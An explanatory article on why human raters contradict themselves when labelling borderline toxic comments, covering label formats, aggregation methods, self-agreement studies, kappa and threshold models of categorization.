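# Why raters contradict themselves on borderline toxic comments, and what binary and Likert labels cannot record

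## What is a toxicity label, and what does it mean for a rater to be inconsistent?

Researchers and moderators usually use the word "toxicity" for hostile or abusive language in online discussion. Many websites find toxic comments with machine-learning models trained on comments that people have labelled. These people are called raters or, in some papers, annotators. A toxicity label is either one rater's recorded judgement or a number computed from several raters' judgements.

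The main datasets share a definition that comes from Jigsaw, a research group within Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) and *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of why raters label comments differently, use almost the same wording. To apply this definition, raters have to predict how an unspecified person would react, and different raters may imagine different people.

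Perspective API, Jigsaw's public scoring service, gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which also rules out direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that used the service as a measuring instrument. The labelled comments remain public.

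### The answers a rater can choose from

The simplest label format is a choice between yes and no. Jigsaw's template uses something close to this for side questions, such as whether a comment contains swear words, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Maybe - I'm not sure". For toxicity itself, the template uses grades. Borkan and colleagues used it for Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, and list the toxicity options as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

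Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had raters label 25,500 of those comments again, with "I'm not sure" as the third option. The appendix to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reproduces the instructions:

| Option | Definition shown to the rater | Numerical code |
|---|---|---|
| Very Toxic | "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or otherwise very likely to make a user leave" | −2 |
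| Toxic | "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave" | −1 |
| I'm not sure | "could be interpreted as toxic depending on the context but you are not sure" | 0 |
| Not Toxic | "neutral, civil, or even nice", and very unlikely to put people off the conversation | 1 |

For the first two options the instructions add another possible effect, that the user gives up on sharing a view.

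*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* uses a five-point scale: "not toxic", "slightly toxic", "moderately toxic", "very toxic" and "extremely toxic". Jigsaw's list has no counterpart to "slightly toxic". Participants labelled 53% of the dataset "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately toxic", and 8% "very" or "extremely toxic".

Goyal and colleagues call their four options a Likert scale. Strictly, a Likert scale is the sum of one person's answers to several statements on the same subject, each answered on a range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A toxicity question is a single item, so it doesn't meet that definition. The labelling literature mostly uses the term loosely for any short set of ordered options, as do Zhang and colleagues.

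### From five answers to one label

Suppose a user comments under a news story, "Did you read past the headline, or was that too much work?" A company recruits raters and shows the comment to five of them, the same number that Goyal and colleagues used for each comment in each group of raters. In Civil Comments, most comments went to between 3 and 10 raters and a few went to as many as thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

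The five raters see only the comment itself. Raters for Civil Comments had no access to the parent comment, the one a comment replies to, according to the notes on the copy distributed through TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. So none of the five knows what provoked the remark about the headline. Two answer "Toxic", one answers "I'm not sure", and two answer "Not Toxic".

Someone now has to make one label out of five answers, and there are several ways to do it:

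- **The fraction.** Two raters of five chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic", so the label is 0.4. Goyal and colleagues train their models on this number, and the TensorFlow copy of Civil Comments stores a fraction too. The undecided rater counts the same as one who found the comment harmless.
- **The majority vote.** Fewer than half chose a toxic option, so the label is 0. An older Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia discussion comments has labels of this kind. TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes* lists 159,571 of them for training and 63,978 for testing, each a 0 or a 1.
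- **The mean code.** The codes −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 average to 0. In part of their analysis Goyal and colleagues count a comment as toxic when the mean falls below 0, so this one just escapes.

These methods can produce conflicting labels for the same comment. If one of the two "Toxic" answers had been "Very Toxic", the mean would drop to −0.2 and the comment would count as toxic, but the fraction would stay at 0.4 and the majority vote at 0.

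Xu and Jurgens (2026) observe in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, that majority voting is common practice and can hide the views of minorities. Zhang and colleagues trace the practice to an assumption that every comment has one correct label, which enough votes will reveal. Researchers also apply majority voting to existing datasets. For a worked example, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses 448,000 comments from Civil Comments and converts the fraction of raters who chose a label into a yes-or-no label by majority.

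A model learns to reproduce its training labels, and researchers check its output against test labels. Borkan and colleagues built their Civil Comments labels for testing. Several of their measures use the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. These measures require every comment to be labeled either toxic or non-toxic, and in their data 8% were labeled toxic. They acknowledge that the method assumes reliable labels, that this assumption does not always hold, and that they rely on having many raters per comment to reduce the problem.

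Averaging over five raters only slightly reduces the effect of one rater's choice. If the undecided rater had chosen "Toxic" that afternoon, the fraction would have been 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the majority label would have been 1 instead of 0. A model that gave the headline comment a high score would then have been marked right instead of wrong.

### Degree, response probability and share of raters

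The stored 0.4 is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a searchable version of Civil Comments, instead presents the percentage as a measure of severity: "the higher the percentage, the more toxic the comment is". Perspective's documentation is more careful. In an example quoted by a user on GitHub, it explains that "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The user wanted to know whether scores from a different set of models were also probabilities of this sort or showed the extent of the toxicity, which is a reasonable question about any toxicity score between 0 and 1.

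The headline comment has at least three such numbers. The first is its degree of toxicity. The comment is snide but much milder than a slur or a threat, so it might be a 0.3 on an imaginary scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as comments get).

The response probability is the chance that a particular rater will label a particular comment "toxic". If a rater called Ana saw the comment many times, with her memory wiped between viewings, and answered "toxic" 40% of the time, her response probability would be 0.4, written p(toxic | comment, Ana) = 0.4. Ben, who has moderated a gaming forum for years, might have a response probability of 0.02 for the same comment.

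The share of raters is the proportion of a group who call the comment toxic when each sees it once. In a large group, it is close to the average of the members' response probabilities, but with five people it can differ noticeably from that average.

One of these numbers can change without the others changing. Suppose all raters agree that the comment is only slightly rude, and all think that slight rudeness is enough to call it toxic. The share of raters who call it toxic is then 1, but the degree is still 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the labels reflect the probability that a rater with limited time and attention finds a comment toxic, while the labels' users want the probability that an average reader would.

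### Disagreeing with others and disagreeing with oneself

Between-rater disagreement means that different raters give the same comment different labels, while within-rater inconsistency means that one rater gives the same comment different labels on different occasions. Both can produce a split vote, and we can't tell from the split alone which one caused it.

Here are three imaginary crowds, each shown the headline comment. The percentages assume that every viewing is independent of the last.

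| Crowd | Share calling it toxic | Two different raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has a response probability of 0.4 | 0.4 | 48% | 48% |
| Half the raters are at 0.7, half at 0.1 | 0.4 | 48% | 30% |
| 40% always answer "toxic", 60% never do | 0.4 | 48% | 0% |

Everyone in the first crowd wavers in the same way, while nobody in the third wavers and the split comes from lasting differences of opinion. If $\bar p$ is the average response probability, two randomly chosen raters disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, whatever the mixture of people. The average rate of self-contradiction equals this probability minus twice the variance of the response probabilities across raters. So the more the raters differ from one another in a lasting way, the less of the split comes from wavering.

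To tell these crowds apart, researchers have to show raters the same comment again, because one answer per rater per comment is not enough.

When two groups of raters label a comment differently, the groups may really differ, or individual raters may be wavering. Goyal and colleagues compared raters who identify as African American, raters who identify as LGBTQ, and a control group who identify as neither. The comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" was labeled toxic by 80% of its control raters and none of its LGBTQ raters. The groups may well have understood the sentence differently, but the example comes from the hundred or so comments with the widest gaps, out of 25,500, and wavering alone would produce some wide gaps. If every rater labeled comments by coin flip, two groups of five would split five to none about once in 512 comments. Among 2,500 such comments,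 that makes about five unanimous splits with no difference between the groups. The study's broader result does not depend on single examples. Across the whole dataset, the LGBTQ group was slightly more likely than the control group to call comments toxic, and the difference was statistically significant.

### The problem as Zhang and colleagues put it

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into four groups: differences among raters, problems with the comments, unclear instructions, and randomness. They place within-rater inconsistency on borderline comments under randomness and discuss it in three sentences. A comment is borderline for a rater who sees it as close to the boundary between toxic and not toxic, so the headline comment is borderline for Ana but not for Ben.

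For such comments, they write, p(toxic | comment, rater) "isn't guaranteed to be binary", even when the comment and the rater stay the same. "Binary" here means exactly 0 or 1. A rater whose probability is 0 or 1 gives the same answer every time, so a single label fully records that rater's verdict. A rater whose probability is 0.4 would call the comment toxic in about 40% of repeated ratings, which a single label cannot show.

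Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the answer format. Likert scales reduce a matter of degree to a few steps, and "we don't have a way to signal a slightly toxic comment", so such comments can go unnoticed. The complaint fits Jigsaw's four options well. A rater who finds the headline comment a little rude must choose between "Toxic", an option for raters who are unsure, and an option whose definition begins with "neutral, civil". (Ian Kivlichan is an author of both the survey and the Goyal study, so the complaint may be about this list.) It fits the five-point scale poorly, because "slightly toxic" is one of the choices. The claim is better read as one about particular sets of options than about Likert scales in general. It is also a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues give no data for it.

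The survey separately treats two other reasons raters contradict themselves. A rater's beliefs may change over a long period, in which case both labels may have been sincere and stable when the rater gave them. A rater may also make a mistake, such as misclicking or reading carelessly. Neither has much to do with the lack of an option for slight toxicity, but contradictions from all three causes look the same in a table of repeated labels.

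Zhang and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, "no existing work" focuses on disagreements that arise from this type of variation. That was a little too strong even in 2023, because their survey later cites a paper by Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy on how stable labels are over time. Perhaps they meant only work on borderline toxic comments, which would make the claim easier to defend. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues found raters answer inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

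## How often do raters contradict their own earlier labels?

The 25% figure comes from Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, a later version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues cite. Such measurements are rare. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which held more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 that reported how far raters agreed with themselves. More than half of these dealt with machine translation, and just one with abusive language. Many of the other papers had no raters to test, but most dataset builders seem to assume that a rater who answers "toxic" today would do so again next month.

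### The same raters, two weeks later

For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 native German speakers with fluent English through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each person labelled 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, half of them in English and half in German. The definition of hateful covered language that threatens or demeans people because of characteristics such as gender or ethnicity, so it was narrower than toxicity. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labelled the texts again, half in the same language as before and half in translation.

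Each round also included four blatant examples of hate speech, to catch raters who weren't reading. Of the 28 raters who finished both rounds, 22 labeled all of these correctly, and the results cover only those 22. They changed their answer between rounds in 25.5% of cases.

Raters contradicted themselves slightly less often when a text came back in the other language (76.9% self-agreement) than when it came back in the same language (72.3%). The researchers had expected the opposite, because people tend to feel swearwords less strongly in a second language. The result is also mild evidence that raters weren't copying remembered answers, since remembering should have helped most when the wording was identical.

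Individual raters repeated their own earlier label for between 20.0% and 91.6% of texts. The lowest figure is well below the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin, even though that rater passed every attention check. The rater may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the most blatant texts in the other, or the data may contain an error. Without this rater, the average would be about 77%.

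Pooling the raters' labels reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. The majority verdict of all 22 raters stayed the same for 88.4% of texts and changed for about 11 of the 96. Most toxicity datasets take their majority from far fewer people.

The 2025 study repeated the exercise with four tasks. Raters judged whether a text was offensive; whether a text was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another; and whether a word referred to anything. Each task had 50 items, which Abercrombie and colleagues chose because the original raters had disagreed on them. Thirty Americans started, and 16 completed both rounds of every task, two weeks apart.

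| Task | Same answer both times | Two different raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Raters were about as inconsistent on a question of logic as they were when judging offensive language, so nothing peculiar to toxicity can fully explain why they contradict themselves.

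The 16 raters also had similar rates of self-agreement, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5% across all four tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Even if all of them had been equally consistent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points, given 200 repeated answers each. So there is little sign that a few careless raters caused most of the contradictions. In the bilingual study, by contrast, the standard deviation was 15.7 points, of which chance would account for about 4.

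### Raw agreement and kappa

The percentages above are raw agreement, the share of repeated labels that match. Raw agreement can overstate a rater's reliability, because someone who answers "not toxic" every time without reading the comments will agree with themselves perfectly.

Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that chance would produce, $p_e$:

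$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. To calculate $p_e$, we keep the proportion of "toxic" answers in each round but assume the two rounds are otherwise unrelated. A rater who calls half the comments toxic in each round would give the same answer twice by chance 50% of the time, because both answers would be "toxic" in a quarter of cases and "not toxic" in another quarter. With an observed agreement of 74.5%, kappa is (0.745 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.49, which matches the kappa that Abercrombie and colleagues report for the bilingual raters.

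For a rater who calls only 10% of comments toxic, chance agreement rises to 82%. If that rater repeats 90% of their answers, kappa is only 0.44. This is lower than the bilingual raters' kappa, even though this rater contradicts themselves much less often.

Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives an example involving agreement between raters. About 14% of the tweets in its dataset were hateful. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.58 for the same answers. Lopsided labels may also explain the results on offensive language in the 2025 study. Raw self-agreement was almost the same as in the bilingual study (74.4% against 74.5%), but the average kappa was lower (0.27 against 0.49).

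Raw agreement shows more directly than kappa how often raters contradict themselves, because subtracting it from 100% gives the self-disagreement rate. Kappa is better for checking whether agreement is high only because many of the comments are easy to label.

### Why some raters do much better

Some raters change far fewer than a quarter of their answers. In *ToxiFrench*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of comments from French online forums. Their main rater labeled 500 of the comments a second time, half of which the rater had originally called toxic. The two sets of labels agreed in 97–98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.96. A second rater agreed with the first about 90% of the time.

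ConvAbuse, which presents a dataset of abusive language in conversations with AI systems, is the only one of the 56 papers that covers abuse. Abercrombie and colleagues report that its expert raters had a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. If the raters had labeled half the texts abusive, their raw agreement would be about 94%, and it would be higher if abuse was rarer. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that these raters were also supervised more closely than their own crowdworkers.

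Expertise may make people consistent, but none of these studies compared experts and crowdworkers on the same comments under the same conditions. The French result also comes from a single person, and some raters in the bilingual study had self-agreement above 90% too.

The interval between the two labels also matters. A rater who sees a comment again after ten minutes may remember their first answer, in which case the repeat tests memory. Of the 56 papers in the review, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval, and in most of the rest, raters repeated the labels in the same session. Two of the papers tested the effect of time directly. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match words between translated sentences and found that consistency fell steadily over one week, two weeks and a month. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad (2017) found more contradictions in ratings as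 the gap grew from minutes to days. In the bilingual study, there was no further decline between two weeks and eight, though few raters had the longer gaps. Two weeks may be long enough for people to forget their answers, and much longer gaps make it harder to tell wavering from a real change of mind.

The contradiction rate also depends on the choice of comments, because any rater will look consistent on a dataset full of friendly remarks and obvious slurs. The 2025 study and the bilingual study found the same rate, although the first used hand-picked contested items and the second used nearly all of an existing test set. Two different raters agreed on the bilingual texts only 64.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the offensive-language items that the researchers had picked for disagreement, so the bilingual texts were at least as contested in practice.

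Some published figures for "self-consistency" do not measure whether raters repeat their earlier labels. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, raters first marked whether a tweet contained hateful language and a targeted group, then judged on the same form whether the tweet was hateful. The final judgement fitted the earlier answers 94.5% of the time. No rater saw the same tweet twice, so this figure does not measure whether they would give the same answers again.

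### A grid for separating opinion from ambiguity

If we know how often raters agree both with themselves and with each other, we might be able to tell why a comment splits them. Abercrombie and colleagues propose a grid for this called the reliability-stability matrix, where "reliability" means agreement between raters and "stability" means raters' agreement with themselves.

| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
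|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own answers** | Subjective: people hold different, lasting views | Straightforward |
| **Raters change their own answers** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor labelling | Systematic errors, or a shift in everyone's values |

The imaginary crowd that is split over the headline comment by lasting differences of opinion belongs in the top left cell, and the crowd in which everyone wavers over it in the same way belongs in the bottom left.

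To test the grid, Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers classify each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, with a third settling disagreements. If the grid worked, raters would have repeated their own earlier labels more often on subjective items than on ambiguous ones. But the three categories did not differ significantly in either type of agreement (p = 0.26).

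The failure may be due more to the test than to the grid. The two judges agreed poorly on how to classify the items, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02, which is practically chance, for the task about words that refer to things. Each item's self-agreement rate also came from only 16 people, so a true rate of 75% could easily come out as 65% or 85%. Every item was contested to begin with, so there were few clearly easy ones for comparison.

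The bottom right cell, where raters agree with one another but not with themselves, is another sign of noise. The calculation with the imaginary crowds implies that this should hardly ever happen if response probabilities stay the same between rounds. Abercrombie and colleagues also expected the cell to be nearly empty, but 14% of the offensive-language items landed there. Some of that may depend on where they set the cutoffs between cells.

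Even with better data, an ambiguous comment can land in the "subjective" cell, because each rater may answer it consistently. Half the raters may read a remark as sarcasm and the other half as sincere, with each person reading it the same way next time. The grid also assigns a comment to one cell for everybody, although the headline comment was borderline for Ana and not for Ben. The two measures can show how much of the disagreement would remain if each rater always gave the same answer, but not whether it comes from the wording or the reader's values.

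### Contested comments in the Jigsaw data

The largest set of repeated toxicity labels comes from Jigsaw's Civil Comments. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found 100,696 repeated labels in it. They wanted to correct the test scores of toxicity classifiers for labels that differ from the answer the rater would usually give. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by the share of raters who called them toxic and calculated the self-disagreement rate in each band.

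For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, the self-disagreement rate was 29.1%. Two different raters of such a comment should disagree about 49% of the time. Individual raters' wavering could therefore account for roughly three fifths of the disagreement between raters, and the rest reflects lasting differences between people. These rates are close to those of the imaginary crowd in which half the raters have a response probability of 0.7 and half 0.1. The calculation is rough because most comments had only a handful of raters, so the share who called each comment toxic is imprecise. If any raters remembered their first answer, the true amount of wavering is higher.

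The result also shows that "contested" and "borderline" are different. Even on comments that split raters almost evenly, raters repeated their earlier answer about 71% of the time. Many of them evidently had no trouble deciding but disagreed with other raters.

Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which one rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. In these cases, about 10% of labels differed from the rater's most common answer. That is probably an underestimate, because the most common answer is calculated from the same few labels. With three labels and two options, for instance, at most one label can differ from the most common answer.

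Gordon and colleagues published this analysis in May 2021, two and a half years before the survey by Zhang and colleagues, so it is another exception to the survey's claim that no such work existed. Limiting the claim to borderline toxic comments doesn't help much, because the analysis groups toxicity labels by how contested the comments were. One could still argue that Gordon and colleagues' main subject was classifier scores, not raters' inconsistency. The bilingual study is harder to explain away. It came out in July 2023, a few months before the survey, and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran is an author of both.

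The bilingual study's results are consistent with the Jigsaw data. Texts that divided the group tended to be the ones on which individuals changed their answers, with a correlation of 0.62. Part of this correlation is expected, because raters who waver on a text will also disagree with each other. The researchers tested whether features such as length, offensive words, political terms and quotations predicted which texts received inconsistent labels. None had a strong effect, though 96 texts are too few to rule much out.

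### One request in two wordings

A finer scale shows how far a rater's judgement moves as well as whether it crosses a line. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined such data because AI companies train chatbots on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of their datasets, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in substance, and found three.

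| What the two requests ask about | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Getting around a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons across the three pairs, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

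The pair about the app is the most relevant to borderline comments. Its two averages are only about a point apart, but more than a fifth of the raters changed their answers by over 30 points. Some must have moved up and others down, so the changes cancelled out and the averages alone would make the judgements look stable. For the reactor pair, the average itself dropped by 15 points, which suggests that many raters reacted to the wording in the same way rather than wavering.

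The contrast with the harmless pair supports only limited conclusions. A rater who starts at 6 on a scale from 0 to 100 can move far only upward. An average of 48 could come from a mix of very high and very low scores, so the typical rater may not have found the request middling. A rater may also reasonably see a difference between two wordings that the researchers judged equivalent.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's quality scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where one person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a greeting and the chatbot's polite answer at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Eighteen of the 44 cases were similar small talk. Because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency, we can't use them to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. They do show that people can waver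 over material that is neither difficult nor offensive, perhaps because they have no real opinion about how good a greeting is.

The same paper also uses "inconsistent" in another sense, for raters whose scores vary widely across different requests on one theme, compared with how much their scores vary in general. A careful rater who gives a low score to a mild question about self-harm and a high score to a dangerous one would count as inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters in this sense from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, and more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. We can't tell from these results what would happen if we removed the raters who contradict themselves.

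### Doubtful comments and changed answers

Unlike the results above, the French dataset records whether a rater found a particular comment borderline, though only for one rater. When the main rater labelled the 500 comments again, the options included "maybe yes" and "maybe no" as well as yes and no. The percentages that Delaval and colleagues report work out to about 43 "maybe" answers and about 11 comments that switched between the yes side and the no side.

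The rater changed sides on about 10 of the 43 doubtful comments (23%) and about one of the other 457. No comment the rater had originally called toxic was later labeled a plain "no". So although the rater's overall self-disagreement rate was about 2%, the rate on doubtful comments was almost as high as the crowdworkers' rate on all comments.

We would expect this if response probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for most comments and in between for a few. But the evidence comes from only one rater and eleven changed answers, and the rater expressed the doubt only while giving the second label. A larger test would be easy to run by asking many raters how sure they are the first time, then having them label the same comments again two weeks later.

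## Why does the same rater judge the same comment differently?

The French rater changed answers on doubtful comments but hardly ever on the rest. Psychologists have a simple model that produces this pattern. They built it to explain how people decide whether an olive is a fruit or chess is a sport, and it works for toxicity almost unchanged.

### The threshold model

Suppose Ana reads the comment about the headline and forms an impression of how toxic it is. Over many readings, her impressions would average out at some degree of toxicity, $s$. On any single reading her impression is $s + e$, where $e$ is noise that can be positive or negative. She compares this impression with her threshold, the degree of toxicity above which she answers "toxic". The threshold can wander too, so on a given reading it is $c + d$, where $c$ is its usual position and $d$ is more noise. She answers "toxic" when

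$$s + e > c + d$$

which is the same as $s - c > d - e$. If the two kinds of noise are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then $d - e$ does as well, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_d^2}$. Ana's response probability is the chance that this combined noise stays below $s - c$:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{s - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when $s = c$. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) gives the same explanation in words for ordinary categories. It attributes inconsistent answers to random variation in how similar a thing seems to the category's typical members and in how much similarity a person requires to count it as a member.

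If two viewings are independent, Ana answers "toxic" both times with probability $p^2$ and "not toxic" both times with probability $(1-p)^2$. She therefore agrees with herself with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and contradicts herself with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Distance between the comment and the threshold | Chance of the likelier answer | Same label twice | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
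| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| 1σ | 84% | 73% | 27% |
| 2σ | 98% | 96% | 4% |

The amount of noise is the same in every row. Contradictions are more common near the threshold only because a small shift is enough to change the answer there. Ana's response probability of 0.4 puts the headline comment a quarter of a σ below her threshold, so she would contradict herself 48% of the time. Ben's probability of 0.02 puts it about two σ below his, so he would contradict himself 4% of the time. A less careful rater has a larger σ, so every comment is fewer σ from the threshold. If Ben's σ doubled, his contradiction rate would rise from 4% to about 26%.

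The noise needn't be random in any deep sense. It covers everything that differs between two readings and that nobody wrote down.

Repeated yes-or-no labels of a comment can reveal only the ratio $(s-c)/\sigma$, not $s$, $c$ or $\sigma$ separately. Suppose Ana perceives a toxicity of 0.30 and has a threshold of 0.35, with a σ of 0.2. She would answer "toxic" 40% of the time. She would do the same if she perceived 0.60 and had a threshold of 0.65, or if she perceived 0.30 and had a threshold of 0.40 and a σ of 0.4. We couldn't tell from more labels of the same comment whether she is a strict rater who finds it mild or a lenient one who finds it fairly nasty. Labels for many comments would help a little, because we could place the comments relative to one another in units of her σ. But this works only if σ is the same for all of them, and only for comments close enough to the threshold that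 she sometimes changes her answer.

The formula for contradictions also holds only if the noise is independent on each viewing. If Ana's threshold drifts over days rather than minutes, she will apply nearly the same threshold to a comment she labels twice in one afternoon, and will contradict herself less often than $2p(1-p)$. This could partly explain why Kiritchenko and Mohammad found more contradictions as the gap grew from minutes to days, though fading memory would have the same effect.

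### Bookends, olives and whales

The classic evidence for this kind of model comes from a study of everyday categories, not toxicity. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them the same questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category, on a scale that ran up to 10.

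Students agreed with one another and with themselves that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. For less clear cases, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. Overall, they changed 12% of their answers. They gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, so two students would disagree on between 17% and 28% of the questions, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread. Students' changes of mind would then account for between two fifths and seven tenths of the disagreement, a range that includes the rough estimate of three fifths for contested comments in the Jigsaw data.

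Twenty years later Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used the published data to test the S-shaped curve itself. The typicality ratings came from different students than the yes-or-no answers, so they could serve as a separate measure of $s$. After an adjustment for differences between categories, Hampton fitted the equation

$$z = -2.91 + 0.57 \times \text{typicality}$$

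where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of students who said yes. The curve explained about 86% of the variation in that share across 482 items. Many of the items were obvious cases that almost any theory would get right, so Hampton also looked at the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of students accepted. The correlation between predicted and actual shares was still 0.85.

With a separate measure of $s$, the equation also gives the threshold and σ, neither of which could be worked out from yes-or-no answers alone. The threshold is where $z$ is 0, at a typicality of about 5.1, and σ is 1/0.57, or about 1.75 points on the typicality scale. However, this σ describes the whole group, so it includes lasting differences between students' thresholds, and an individual's σ would be smaller. Hampton acknowledges the problem in a footnote, but points out that the items that split the group were also the ones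 on which individuals changed their minds.

More students accepted tomatoes as fruit than the typicality ratings predicted, and fewer accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish. Hampton suggests that appearance counts for more when people rate how typical a thing is than when they decide whether it belongs to the category. There may be similar exceptions among toxic comments. For example, a friendly message full of swearing resembles abuse on the surface, but few careful readers would call it abusive. No single number for perceived toxicity would predict the labels of such comments well.

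### When the reading changes

Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, propose a mechanism that would generate the noise in $s$. In their account, people make up an answer on the spot from whatever clues come to mind, rather than looking up a stored one, and different clues may come to mind a few days later. When Koriat and Sorka asked nine people to list their considerations on whether an egg is an animal, the lists included that eggs come from chickens, contain DNA and cannot breathe, and that strict vegans won't eat them.

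In one version of their model, a person draws up to seven clues at random and goes with the majority, stopping early if three in a row point the same way. In a simpler case, Ana always draws seven. If 60% of the clues she might think of favour "toxic", the majority of her seven will do so 71% of the time, and she will contradict herself on 41% of repeats. If 70% favour "toxic", the rate falls to 22%, and at 90% it is below 1%. The result looks much like the threshold model, with the noise coming from the small sample of clues.

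Attention is one reason the clues a rater uses to judge toxicity can change. Zhang and colleagues describe "buried" toxicity, where a long comment contains one nasty passage that a hurried reader can miss. They also describe raters who save time by looking for swear words. Such a rater might flag the apology "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud.", which a toxicity classifier wrongly labeled as abuse. Zhang and colleagues use these habits to explain why raters disagree with one another, but the same person can also skim a comment on one day and read it properly on another.

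Raters can also change their judgement because they imagine a different context on a second reading. The five raters of the headline comment couldn't see what it was replying to, so they had to guess, and a sneer at an insult is easier to forgive than a sneer at an honest question. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which people changed their judgements of most comments after seeing the context. If real context has such a large effect, imagining a different one could easily change a borderline label, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

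Raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, reviewed their conflicting answers and discussed why they had disagreed. Some conflicts came from errors, and in others both answers were correct. Most of the rest came from different interpretations of the comment, and the raters usually accepted the other interpretation as valid. A person who sees two interpretations as valid might well choose one this week and the other next week, but the study did not test this because it compared raters only with one another.

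Even if Ana imagines the same context twice, she can change her idea of what makes a comment toxic. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) asked 60 students to sort 132 items into six categories twice, about a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as sports, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Researchers had usually explained such changes by saying that people's threshold for including an item had moved. Verheyen and colleagues suspected that people also switch criteria. Someone who thinks of sport as competition will accept chess and darts, while someone who thinks of it as physical effort is more likely to accept hiking.

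To check, they fitted a statistical model that sorted people into two groups per category according to which items they favoured, and separately estimated how strict each person was. They treated each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. For 73% of the students, the model put the two sessions in different groups for at least one of the six categories. In any one category, between 12% and 28% of the students who had changed an answer also changed group.

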